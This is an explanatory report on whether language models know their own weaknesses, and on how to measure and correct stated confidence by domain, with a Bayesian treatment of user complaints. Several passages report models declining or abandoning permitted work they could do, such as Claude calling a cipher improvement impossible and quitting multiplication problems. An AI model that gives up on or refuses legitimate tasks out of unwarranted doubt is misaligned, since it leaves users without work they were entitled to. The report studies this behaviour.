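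Even these small values may not come from self-knowledge. If a strong model usually says yes and a weak one usually says no, the more confident model will often be the one that is right, even if neither can tell which questions it will get right. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition problems, where the average over all pairs was 0.072.

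This exception came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model, trained to work through problems before answering, and one model without that training. Many of the reasoning models had solved the problem while considering whether they could, so their confidence reflected a finished attempt that the other model had not made. There was no significant relationship in pairs of two reasoning models or of two models without the training.

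So the mathematics result is not evidence of introspection, if introspection means judging an ability without using it. The distinction matters less to users, because a model's self-assessment is still useful if it comes from attempting the problem without showing the work. Where tasks are quick to attempt, a model can do this whenever someone asks.

Moran and Whiting's study has two limits that matter for domain weakness. Each model gave one yes-or-no answer per question, so the study could not measure fine differences in confidence. It also looked at questions individually, and a tendency too faint to detect on one question might show up in an average over hundreds. Kim and Moon's results for whole kinds of task make that less likely, at least for images.

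### Information that the model does not report

A model may contain information about its own weaknesses that its self-reports leave out. Ashuach and colleagues looked for such information in three small models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use a model's internal activity as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activity. On the full set of questions, a model's own activity generally gave little or no advantage.

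But the models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of the questions, so one model's activity was a good substitute for another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that only one model answered correctly. On the factual ones, a model's own activity predicted its success about 5% better than another model's did, but it still gave no advantage in mathematics. A plausible reason is that each model has memorized a somewhat different set of facts, while the same calculations are hard for all of them.

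This is the best evidence here for privileged self-knowledge, but researchers extracted the information with a probe, so the model may not be able to put it into words. The effect is also small, and *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a predictor trained on many models' results was as accurate about other models as about the model it was built from.

Models can act on some of what they know about their own abilities. In a game from *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a model either answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate. Most of the models tested, which are now old, tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly before. The correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly never exceeded 0.32, and visible features such as the question's length explain part of that correlation.

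Kim and Moon found a more practical signal in the probability that a language model assigns to each answer it might give, which software can read even if the model never mentions it. They averaged this probability over just five questions of each kind, without using the correct answers. The average tracked each model's particular weaknesses better than the model's advance predictions did, with a correlation of +0.26 compared with +0.12. The confidence that models stated in words after each answer carried little of the same information. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant is weak at reading charts will therefore learn more from giving it five chart questions and reading these probabilities than from asking it.

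### When models underestimate themselves

An assistant can also overestimate or underestimate its overall ability. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident. Of the 26 open models whose predictions Kim and Moon could analyze, 23 expected to do better than they did. On average, the 26 models predicted 84% accuracy and achieved 72%. But two of the strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18.

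A small experiment with multiplication produced a much larger gap. An independent researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve problems to solve without tools, ranging from three-digit to 14-digit numbers. Asked first for its confidence in each, Claude gave 92% for the easiest problem and 3% for a pair of seven-digit numbers. It then solved the first four problems and gave up on the rest, calling the task "essentially impossible". In another version, the researcher told it to attempt every problem and to solve each by two methods until the results matched. Claude got all 12 right, although it had still put its chances on the six largest at under 1%.

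The low figures were more accurate in the first version than in the second. In the first, Claude stopped at the seven-digit problem, so 3% was a fair forecast of what would happen, though it underestimated what Claude could do if made to persist and check its work. The requirement to attempt every problem seems to have mattered more than Claude's stated confidence. Telling Claude that another copy had solved all 12 problems raised its score to only six or seven, and it reached 12 while its stated confidence was still below 1%.

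The experiment is too small to show how common such gaps are. The researcher ran each version four times, discarded the most unusual run, and used a public chat website, where the company's hidden instructions could have affected the results. GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also gave very low estimates for the largest problems, but the researcher could not rule out that they had used a calculator. The wording of the request also made a large difference. Claude gave itself a 0.1% chance of correctly multiplying two nine-digit numbers when asked only to estimate its chance, and 15% to 25% when it also had to do the calculation.

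### Beliefs about older systems

Models may underestimate themselves because they learned about their abilities from descriptions of weaker predecessors. Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that models became able to solve long-standing mathematical problems before their training data could reflect it, so they expect to fail and make little effort. In an earlier example he gives, DeepSeek-R1 called it impossible to write out the 1,023 moves that solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, although a language model can certainly list a thousand moves. Goedecke concedes that it is hard to tell whether such a refusal comes from low expectations or from the model's awareness that its answers have a maximum length.

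Blandfort and Pawar's results fit the first part of this argument. They suggest that models describe themselves using a general picture of AI assistants, learned from text about them. But the results do not show that this picture is out of date, and on the capability evaluation, models rated themselves above AI agents in general.

Several accounts from 2026 describe models that gave up too early. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. At first Claude would not engage and insisted that no improvement was possible. The researcher replied that models tend to think so and therefore don't try, and later sent a few more messages telling it to keep looking for something new and difficult. Within days it found an attack 200 to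 800 times faster than the previous best.

Anthropic reports a similar case involving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. An employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. The employee told it to try again, mostly with messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it made a large advance on a related problem. The hypothesis says that certain points all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%.

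According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about loops in networks, in response to a prompt from OpenAI. In the prompt, OpenAI told the model not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up.

These accounts show that models sometimes stop working on problems they can solve or advance, and that they can succeed after someone tells them to continue. The accounts do not show that encouragement made the difference. In the AES and Riemann cases, Claude also had days more computing time, and the AES messages changed its instructions by telling it to look for new ideas instead of easy ones. Neither account includes a comparison in which Claude had the same time and instructions but no encouragement. *OpenFrontiers*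 (2026) likewise reports that models working on open problems "tend to give up early", but this finding about effort does not establish the cause.

Inherited beliefs about AI may cause Claude to give up, but this is still a conjecture, and Anthropic presents it as one. It writes that Claude was skeptical "possibly" because its training had taught it two different beliefs, one about the difficulty of open problems and the other about the limitations of AI models. In the AES messages that Anthropic quotes, Claude's stated reason is that AES is "the most-studied block cipher in existence". That reason is about the cipher rather than AI, and a human cryptographer might well have given it too.

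Outdated beliefs about mathematics itself are easier to demonstrate. In July 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for more than 80 years. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude a couple of days later about the state of opinion before the discovery. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

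A model can hold such a belief and still reach the right answer. minimaxir (2026) showed the counterexample to 14 models without web access, and seven checked the calculation and confirmed it. Five rejected it based on a faulty calculation, so their mistake may not have come from what they had learned about the conjecture. A model can check a belief about its own weakness in the same way, if it attempts the task and can verify the result.

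A model is also often right to doubt that it can solve an open problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 per attempt, and 63 remained unsolved. But the newest model in the test was the only one to solve any, so the statement that AI cannot solve such problems was true only of the earlier models tested.

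## Reading and correcting stated confidence in each domain

An assistant that cannot tell which domains it is weak in can still state its confidence in each answer as a number. A tester who grades enough of these answers can work out how far to trust the stated confidence in each domain. If the numbers are wrong in a consistent way, the tester can also correct them without changing the model.

Stated confidence is only one signal of how sure a model is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes it from the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its answer, and from behavior such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly on another, so anyone reporting a finding about confidence needs to include how they measured that confidence.

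For the Metacognitive Profile Atlas, Cacioli gave 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each in a new conversation. Cacioli asked for a letter from A to D, then a number from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certain), but not for any reasoning. Cacioli sorted MMLU's subjects into six domains, with 250 questions each, and calculated each model's AUROC in each domain.

### Where confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

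The corrected second version of the atlas gives these results:

| Domain | Mean AUROC | Models for which it ranked first | Models for which it ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

On applied questions, which include law, medicine and accounting, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about three times in four, compared with about two times in three on formal reasoning. The top and bottom of the ranking of domains are reliable. When Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, the applied domain ranked first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. The order of the domains in between could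 easily be due to chance.

The applied domain, where the models' confidence was best at flagging mistakes, also had the lowest accuracy, at 83%, compared with 92% for the humanities. So a user who ignores assistants' confidence figures in law and medicine, having learned that assistants are weak there, would be discarding the most informative ones. Cacioli suggests that a professional question often depends on a specific fact that the model either has or lacks, while a series of plausible steps can lead to a wrong answer on a formal problem. Nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

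The atlas is much less informative about any single model. Cacioli split the questions into random halves and compared each model's pattern across the six domains in one half with its pattern in the other. The median correlation was only 0.16. A model's overall AUROC was far more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 across models. The domain patterns are unstable because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and good models give few wrong ones. The median was 20 errors per model and domain. Claude Opus 4.6 made eight errors in the humanities, and the 95% interval for its AUROC of 0.704 there runs from 0.42 to 0.94. The model GLM-5's AUROC in natural science rose from 0.555 to 0.709 when it answered the same questions again three months later. It made three errors in that domain in the first run and four in the second.

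Even the most striking profile is doubtful for this reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, no better than chance, in natural science. Cacioli argues that sampling noise cannot explain the difference, because the intervals do not overlap. But the model made only seven errors in science, and one more with very low confidence would have raised its AUROC there to about 0.55. The atlas is good evidence that language models' confidence tends to be less informative in science, but only weak evidence that this is true of a particular model.

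A different kind of test agrees about science. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gave four small open models 5,000 trivia questions and took as confidence the average log-probability of the words in each answer. The study, which appeared in March and which Cacioli corrected in July, uses signal detection theory, a method from psychology for measuring how well an observer tells two states apart. It scores each domain by the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence figure removes:

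(information that confidence gives about correctness) / (total uncertainty about correctness).

A score of 0 means that a model's stated confidence gives no information about whether its answer is correct, and a score of 1 means that it fully determines whether the answer is correct. Science and technology had the lowest score for all four models, from 0.08 for Gemma 2 to 0.26 for the base version of Llama 3. Popular culture had the highest score for three of the models and sports for the fourth, with scores from 0.28 to 0.35.

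These questions, models and confidence signals all differ from those in the atlas, so the weakness in science is less likely to be an oddity of one exam. However, the original marking software rejected 53% of one model's right answers, mostly because they were inside a longer sentence. Correcting this made the science result more consistent across models, since Gemma 2 had previously been weakest in geography. But in a later check, 18% of the answers that the corrected software still rejected were right.

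The results also depend heavily on how the tester asks. Twenty of the models in the atlas had taken another test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. How well those choices separated right answers from wrong ones was unrelated to how well the models' stated confidence did. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers on that test, yet its stated confidence had a respectable AUROC of 0.769 in the atlas. A finding that a model "doesn't know when it is wrong" about chemistry may therefore apply only to the way the tester asked.

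### Too confident on hard questions, not confident enough on easy ones

How much to raise or lower the figures themselves is a question of calibration, and here the direction of the error changes with difficulty. Michael and colleagues, who had registered their analysis plan in advance, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The average overconfidence of nine points combined large errors in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4, whose own average was also about nine points, shows the pattern clearly:

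| Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | After subtracting 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a given answer is true | 96% | 52% | +44 | +35 |
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 71% | 45% | +26 | +17 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 84% | +8 | −1 |
| Estimating lifespans | 50% | 54% | −4 | −13 |
| Science trivia | 92% | 97% | −5 | −14 |
| Reading comprehension | 83% | 99% | −16 | −25 |

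The last column shows the effect of lowering the model's stated confidence uniformly across domains. This corrects its confidence on trivia questions, but leaves it badly overconfident on logic puzzles and makes it underconfident on reading comprehension, which it gets almost entirely right. The average absolute error rises from about 17 points to almost 18. An assistant that responds to every complaint by sounding less sure of everything would make the same mistake.

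Tasks differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test that varies only the difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and a minimum age that the person reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within a certain number of years. US life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

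This pattern, the hard-easy effect, also appears in studies of people. It occurs whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does, so it doesn't require vanity or modesty. A model that always gave 80% would be overconfident in every domain where it scored below 80% and underconfident in every domain where it scored above 80%. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found the same effect in models and reports that their confidence responds even less to difficulty than people's does. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam could recognize the hardest tasks as hard, but that on easier tasks their judgments of difficulty were barely related to their success.

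The effect may be smaller in current assistants. On LifeEval, ten extra points of difficulty added about seven points of overconfidence in models that answer directly, but fewer than two in reasoning models. Some of the reasoning models seem to have memorized the life tables. The contrast remained when Michael and colleagues excluded answers that showed signs of memorization, but this left few answers from those models.

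Difficulty also depends on the model. The logic puzzles that Claude Sonnet 4 mostly failed were easy for OpenAI's o3, which got 97% of them right with an average confidence of 82%. On all six tasks, o3 was either underconfident or within two points of its actual accuracy, so following advice to be humbler would have made its confidence less accurate on almost all of them. A complaint that an assistant is weak at tax law, if true, is a reason to check whether its confidence on tax questions is too high, but not to lower its confidence about Python, which may already be too low.

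### How an average hides errors within domains

Overconfidence in one domain can completely cancel out underconfidence in another when the results are combined. Suppose an assistant gives 90% confidence to all of its answers. It is right on 570 of 600 questions about contract law (95%) and 330 of 400 about organic chemistry (82.5%). In total it is right on 900 of 1,000, or 90%, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

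| Domain | Questions | Stated confidence | Right answers | Observed accuracy | Errors expected at 90% | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 600 | 90% | 570 | 95% | 60 | 30 |
| Organic chemistry | 400 | 90% | 330 | 82.5% | 40 | 70 |
| Both | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% | 100 | 100 |

The chemist who relies on the 90% figure finds almost twice as many errors as expected, and the lawyer finds half as many as expected. Both could report this accurately, but a developer who looked only at the bottom row would have no reason to believe either of them.

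Real models make errors like these. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested 12 language models on four benchmarks. They trained a program to find groups of questions on which a model's confidence was wrong in the same direction, rather than starting from named domains. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worst group was at least six points higher than the overall error. Those groups contained 41% of the questions on average. In several model families, calibration became more uneven as the models got larger. The models had not yet been trained as assistants, so the exact figures may not apply to assistants.

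*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) warns that an average over all questions can also mislead, because easy domains with high accuracy can dominate it and hide poor calibration in harder ones. It addresses this by calculating the error in each domain and then giving every domain equal weight. This keeps large domains from dominating the average, but only the separate figures show which domain needs correcting.

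### Correcting confidence by domain

A developer or operator can use the same table to correct the model's stated confidence. They first group marked answers by domain and compare the stated confidence with the observed accuracy in each. They then write a rule, or map, that replaces the stated confidence with the observed accuracy. In the example, a stated 90% becomes 95% for contract law and 82.5% for organic chemistry. The map can run outside the model, in the software that displays its answers.

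Real assistants use more than one confidence level, so the map needs a value for each. The simplest method, histogram binning, sorts answers into bands, such as 80–90%, and replaces every figure in a band with the accuracy observed there. It needs many answers in every band. Platt scaling uses fewer data because it fits just two numbers, w and b, to the record of right and wrong answers:

logit(corrected confidence) = w × logit(stated confidence) + b,

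where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If w is less than 1, the correction pulls all figures towards 50%, and b moves them all up or down. With w = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 55%.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, found that Platt scaling consistently worked better than histogram binning and two other methods. They applied Platt scaling to confidence that models express in phrases such as "I believe" and "probably". Other language models estimated how confident each answer would sound to a reader. The system corrected that estimate, looked up hedging phrases that convey roughly the corrected figure, and had a language model rewrite the answer with them, so users can get the corrected confidence without seeing a percentage. On questions like those used to fit the correction, this reduced calibration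 error by up to 58%.

The last step is to test the map on fresh questions, because a map of this kind will perfectly fit the questions used to build it, even if the differences between domains were due to luck. In the chemistry example, if the corrected figure of 82.5% is accurate, 200 new questions should produce about 165 correct answers, give or take 13, compared with 180 under the old figure of 90%.

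The amount of data limits how finely stated confidence can be corrected. With 400 chemistry questions, the margin of error on the observed accuracy is about 3.7 points, well below the 7.5-point gap between confidence and accuracy. With 40 questions, it is about 12 points, and the gap could be due to chance. Splitting 400 questions into ten confidence bands leaves an average of only 40 in each. For domains with few questions, it is therefore safer to shrink the correction towards the one fitted to all domains together.

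A map of a model's overconfidence by domain also applies only to that model. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared a small general-purpose Llama model with a version trained further on medical text. The medical version chose the right definition of a medical term 74.1% of the time and the general one 76.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The medical version scored 53.1% on recognizing whether a word was a technical term in its context, and the general one scored 58.8%. The medical version was also clearly more overconfident on both tasks. An operator who applied the general model's map to the medical version, or assumed that a specialist needed no correction, would have given doctors confidence figures that were too high.

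### Groups that overlap

A question can belong to several groups at once. For example, one about drug regulation is both medical and legal, and it may also be in Thai. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which covered more than 100 languages, found that calibration differs systematically between English and other languages. Separate maps for medicine, law and Thai could give the same answer three different confidence figures. A map for every combination would avoid this, but 20 domains and 10 languages make 200 combinations, most with very few marked answers.

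Multicalibration addresses this problem by requiring a single set of confidence figures to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even where the groups overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use a standard definition. For each group, take every confidence level, square the difference between that confidence and the observed accuracy, and average the squares, weighting each level by its share of the group's answers. The result must be no greater than

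α / μ,

where α is the tolerance that the developer chooses and μ is the group's share of all answers. Small groups therefore get more leeway.

The procedure corrects one patch at a time. A patch is the set of answers in one group at one confidence level. The procedure starts with the patch that has the largest squared gap multiplied by its share of all answers. In the example, this product is 0.075² × 40% = 0.00225 for organic chemistry and 0.05² × 60% = 0.0015 for contract law, so the procedure first changes the chemistry figures to 82.5%. If α is 0.002, it stops there because contract law is already within the tolerance. If α is 0.001, it also changes contract law to 95%. When groups overlap, correcting one can change the gap in another, so the procedure rechecks all groups until every one is within the tolerance.

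Fedorova and colleagues tested this on answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to four sets of questions. Their Brier scores, for which lower is better, show how much comes from correcting by topic:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One map for all questions | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Multicalibration by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |

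A single map achieved most of the improvement. Adding topics reduced the remaining score by 7% on MMLU, 11% on MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, and 23% on PopQA. An operator with few marked answers can reasonably start with one good overall map, as long as somebody checks that it hasn't made calibration worse in an important domain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that overall maps improved calibration on average but often damaged it on questions where it had been good.

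Multicalibration needs marked answers to questions like those users will ask. A correction fitted to trivia questions may fail on political ones, and answers in many domains are expensive to mark. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a more capable model could do the marking, though its judgments may differ from people's. With a long list of groups, the procedure can also overfit, correcting for accidents in the data. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a version for very large datasets that includes protections against overfitting. On its developers' own platform, this version reduced calibration error in 86% of more than 120 machine-learning models.

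### Why remapping cannot create discrimination

In the chemistry example, all 400 answers still have the same confidence after the correction, so the chemist cannot tell which ones are wrong. More generally, a map that always turns higher figures into higher figures keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. Rounding also creates ties, which no map can break. On LifeEval, the models that answer directly gave a multiple of five 91% of the time.

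Correcting by domain can still raise the AUROC over all questions. In the example it rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because contract law answers now rank above chemistry answers and are more often right. Within each domain it stays at 0.5. The improvement comes entirely from knowing the domain, which the user already knew, so a higher overall AUROC after a correction is not evidence that the assistant has got better at spotting its own mistakes.

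Good calibration can hide weak discrimination. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of getting confidence from MedGemma, a small model that answers questions about medical images. It measures calibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands. On the easiest benchmark, a method that combines several differently worded requests had an error of only 0.050, but its AUROC was 0.693. The paper's own method, which retrains the model, had an error of 0.184 and an AUROC of 0.926. The first method's error was low because all its confidence figures were close to the model's average accuracy. A doctor deciding which image readings to check would be better off with the retrained model, despite its larger calibration error, and an operator could then try to correct its figures with a map.

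On the hardest benchmark, where the models were right on only 20% to 24% of the questions, no method separated right answers from wrong ones, and all the AUROCs were close to 0.5. The best a map that corrects stated confidence could do there is give every answer a confidence of about one in five. That would be accurate, and a good reason not to rely on any of the answers.

Improving discrimination takes new information about the individual answer. Fedorova and colleagues took it from the reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote before answering. Among the computer security answers that their topic correction had placed between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was only 50% where the reasoning included more than one serious candidate answer, and 91% on the rest. This band had fewer than 90 answers, but adding groups based on the reasoning to the topics also reduced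 the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15% on the four full question sets. Groups based on the reasoning alone did better than topics alone on every set except PopQA. For this model, signs of hesitation in the reasoning were usually a better guide to whether an answer was right than the question's domain.

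## Weighing a user's complaint against the domain record

A user who writes "You are bad at tax law. You got three of my questions wrong" is giving the assistant three observations. If the assistant has a domain record in tax, or at least an aggregate score, it can work out how much three failures should change its estimate of its accuracy. The calculation is easy if the three questions are a fair sample of what the user asked, but they usually aren't, because people complain about failures and don't mention successes.

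### Three failures as data

The beta-binomial model is a suitable tool. It treats each tax question as a separate trial that the assistant has a fixed but unknown probability of getting right. That probability is its accuracy in tax, and a beta distribution describes what the evidence so far suggests about it. The distribution has two parameters, which work like counts of right and wrong answers. Each new right answer adds 1 to the first parameter, and each new wrong answer adds 1 to the second. The mean of the distribution is the first parameter divided by the sum of both.

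Suppose an assistant averages 84% accuracy across all domains. Before seeing any tax results, an analyst might start from a Beta(42, 8) prior, which has a mean of 0.84 and carries the weight of 50 questions. The choice of 50 should reflect how much the assistant's domains differ. This prior has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so it suits an assistant whose accuracy in a domain is typically within about five points of its average.

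Now suppose the assistant has a tax record of 164 right answers out of 200, or 82%. Adding the 164 right answers to 42 and the 36 wrong ones to 8 gives Beta(206, 44), with a mean of 0.824. This estimate lies between the tax record and the general average, an effect called shrinkage. The record gets 80% of the weight because it supplies 200 of the 250 questions. The three failures the user reports change the distribution to Beta(206, 47) and lower the estimate to 0.814.

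An assistant without a tax record starts at 0.84, and the same three failures lower it to 42/53, or 0.792. The complaint has nearly five times as much effect because it is weighed against only 50 questions' worth of evidence instead of 250.

The user may also have received right answers and not mentioned them. If there were seven, both estimates recover part of the loss:

| Evidence | Tax record of 164 out of 200 | No tax record |
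|---|---|---|
| Before the complaint | 0.824 | 0.840 |
| After three reported failures | 0.814 | 0.792 |
| After three failures and seven unreported right answers | 0.819 | 0.817 |

Three errors in ten is still worse than either starting estimate, so both estimates fall, but the estimate for the assistant without a record now drops by about two points instead of five.

These figures depend on the starting weight given to the assistant's average score. If its domains typically differ from that average by ten points instead of five, the average counts only as much as about 12 questions, and three failures lower the estimate without a domain record to 0.68. A low starting weight makes sense for an unusual domain, where the average predicts performance poorly. The starting weight has little effect when the record of 200 questions is included.

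The user may also be wrong about the errors. If the assistant thinks each reported error has a 60% chance of being real, the three reports count on average as 1.8 wrong answers and 1.2 right ones. Without a tax record, this raises the estimate from 0.792 to 0.815.

A narrower complaint can have a much larger effect. Suppose all three questions were about the medical deduction, the weak spot that DAPLab found in one strong model, and the record of 200 questions includes none about that deduction. If accuracy varies so much between tax topics that the tax average counts as only ten questions' worth of evidence about any one topic, three failures lower the estimate for the medical deduction from 0.824 to 0.634, but the estimate for tax law as a whole changes little.

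### How the complaint reached the assistant

Adding three failures to the count treats them as the results of three randomly chosen tax questions. A better model includes the decision to complain. Suppose every user asks ten tax questions and complains if the assistant gets three or more wrong. Its accuracy on these questions is either 84%, as its general average suggests, or 60%, which would be a serious weakness.

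At 84% accuracy, the probability of three or more errors in ten questions is 0.21. At 60%, it is 0.83. A complaint from a user the developer picked in advance is therefore about four times as likely at 60% accuracy as at 84%. This likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of the serious weakness. If the developer initially gave it a 10% chance, the complaint raises the odds from 1 to 9 to about 4 to 9, or 31%.

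Learning how many questions the user asked can change this a lot:

| What the assistant learns | Likelihood ratio | A 10% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Three errors in three questions | 15.6 | 63% |
| Three or more errors in ten | 4.0 | 31% |
| Exactly three errors in ten | 1.5 | 14% |
| Exactly three errors in 20 | 0.05 | under 1% |

Exactly three errors in ten is weaker evidence of low accuracy than "three or more", because an assistant with 60% accuracy would probably have made at least four. Three errors in 20 is evidence of competence, since an assistant with 84% accuracy would make about three on average and one with 60% accuracy would make eight. One of the most useful things an assistant can ask the user is therefore how many questions they asked in total.

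A developer who finds one complaint among a thousand users learns almost nothing about the assistant's accuracy. At 84% accuracy about 206 of them would complain, and at 60% about 833, so at least one complaint is practically certain either way. The number of complaints would show which accuracy is right, but in practice most dissatisfied users never write in. If only one in 50 does, the developer should expect about four complaints at 84% accuracy and 17 at 60%, but has to know what share of dissatisfied users write in to interpret the count. It is easier to compare the complaint rate with last month's, or with the rate in other domains. The comparison between domains assumes that people notice errors equally often in each, which is doubtful for tax, where users sometimes learn of errors from the authorities.

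The assistant is more like the developer who picked a user in advance than the developer who reads an angry post on social media. It would have been talking to this user even if the user hadn't complained, so the ratio of four is roughly right. The developer on social media sees the post only because somebody was angry enough to write it.

Users also choose which domain to complain about. Suppose someone asks ten questions in each of ten domains, and the assistant is 84% accurate in all of them. There is a 90% chance that it makes three or more errors in at least one domain. Most such users could then honestly report a domain in which the assistant did badly, even though it is equally accurate in all of them.

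If the assistant has a record, the 10% suspicion needs explaining. A result of 164 out of 200 is more than four billion times as likely at 84% accuracy as at 60%, so the record would reduce any ordinary suspicion to almost nothing. A 10% suspicion is reasonable only if it is a suspicion that the record doesn't apply, perhaps because the user's questions differ from the test questions or something has changed since the test. So when a complaint contradicts a good record, the assistant should mainly ask whether the record applies to the answers this user is getting.

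### From three answers to a whole field

"You are bad at tax law" is also a prediction about questions that the user hasn't asked. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make such predictions. The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks that included all the subjects in MMLU and a set of reasoning tasks designed to be hard for language models.

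Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no revision, so people don't generalize from every question to every other. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the earlier answer was right. People therefore generalize in fairly consistent ways. On 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted chance of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

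It can be reasonable to react more to failures than to successes. With a Beta(42, 8) starting point, one wrong answer lowers the estimate by 1.6 points, while one right answer raises it by 0.3, because a right answer was already expected. People go wrong by applying what they learn to the wrong questions. BERT predicts that someone who sees a model fail an easy question about color will tend to doubt it on complex chemistry. That inference would make sense about a person, who would normally learn colors long before chemistry, but language models often don't follow this pattern. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly tracked which players swapped positions in one soccer match but failed an almost identical problem. Seeing its right answers had raised people's expectations for the questions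 it failed.

Vafa and colleagues also scored how well the answers of eight models matched people's expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched best, with 0.569. When the scoring represented cautious users, who rely on a model only if they are at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.392. The differences under cautious scoring are small, and BERT estimated the expectations used in this part. The models are old, and the respondents judged unnamed models from a single answer, so users with years of practice may do better.

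The study didn't cover complaints, but it gives a reason to trust the user's report of three errors more than their conclusion that the assistant is weak in tax law. People generalize from errors in ways that work better for judging other people than for judging language models, and they may attribute the errors to the wrong field. Three arithmetic slips on a tax form, for example, may reflect a problem with arithmetic rather than tax law.

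### Evidence about one's own reliability

A complaint about the assistant's ability is evidence about how reliable its opinion is on whether a dental bill is deductible, not about the bill itself. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, and they disagree about whether it should change the opinion itself.

Sherrilyn Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), argues that it should, and gives a rule for how much. Her example is a witness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer, having watched the crime, and who then learns from psychologists that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Suppose the research shows that witnesses who are 95% sure are right 70% of the time. The witness now believes both "I am 95% confident" and "when I am 95% confident, the objective probability that I am right is 70%". Together, these imply that the objective probability is 70%. Roush then applies the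 Principal Principle, associated with the philosopher David Lewis, by which confidence in a claim should equal what one takes its objective probability to be. So the witness should become 70% confident. Her rule, which she calls Re-Cal, is

P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = n and PR(q | P_old(q) = n) = z) = z,

where q is the claim, P is the person's confidence, PR is objective probability, n is the present confidence, and z is how often the person is right when that confident.

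A correction map for stated confidence applies the same idea using measured data. The rule can also raise confidence, since an assistant that learns it is usually underconfident on easy questions should be more confident in its answers to them.

A user's complaint gives much less reliable information about z than a series of experiments does. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to such uncertain evidence by averaging the possible corrections, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an assistant is 90% confident in a tax answer. After the complaint, it thinks there is a 31% chance that its tax answers at this confidence level are right only 65% of the time, and a 69% chance that its confidence is accurate. Its new confidence should be 0.31 × 65% + 0.69 × 90%, or about 82%.

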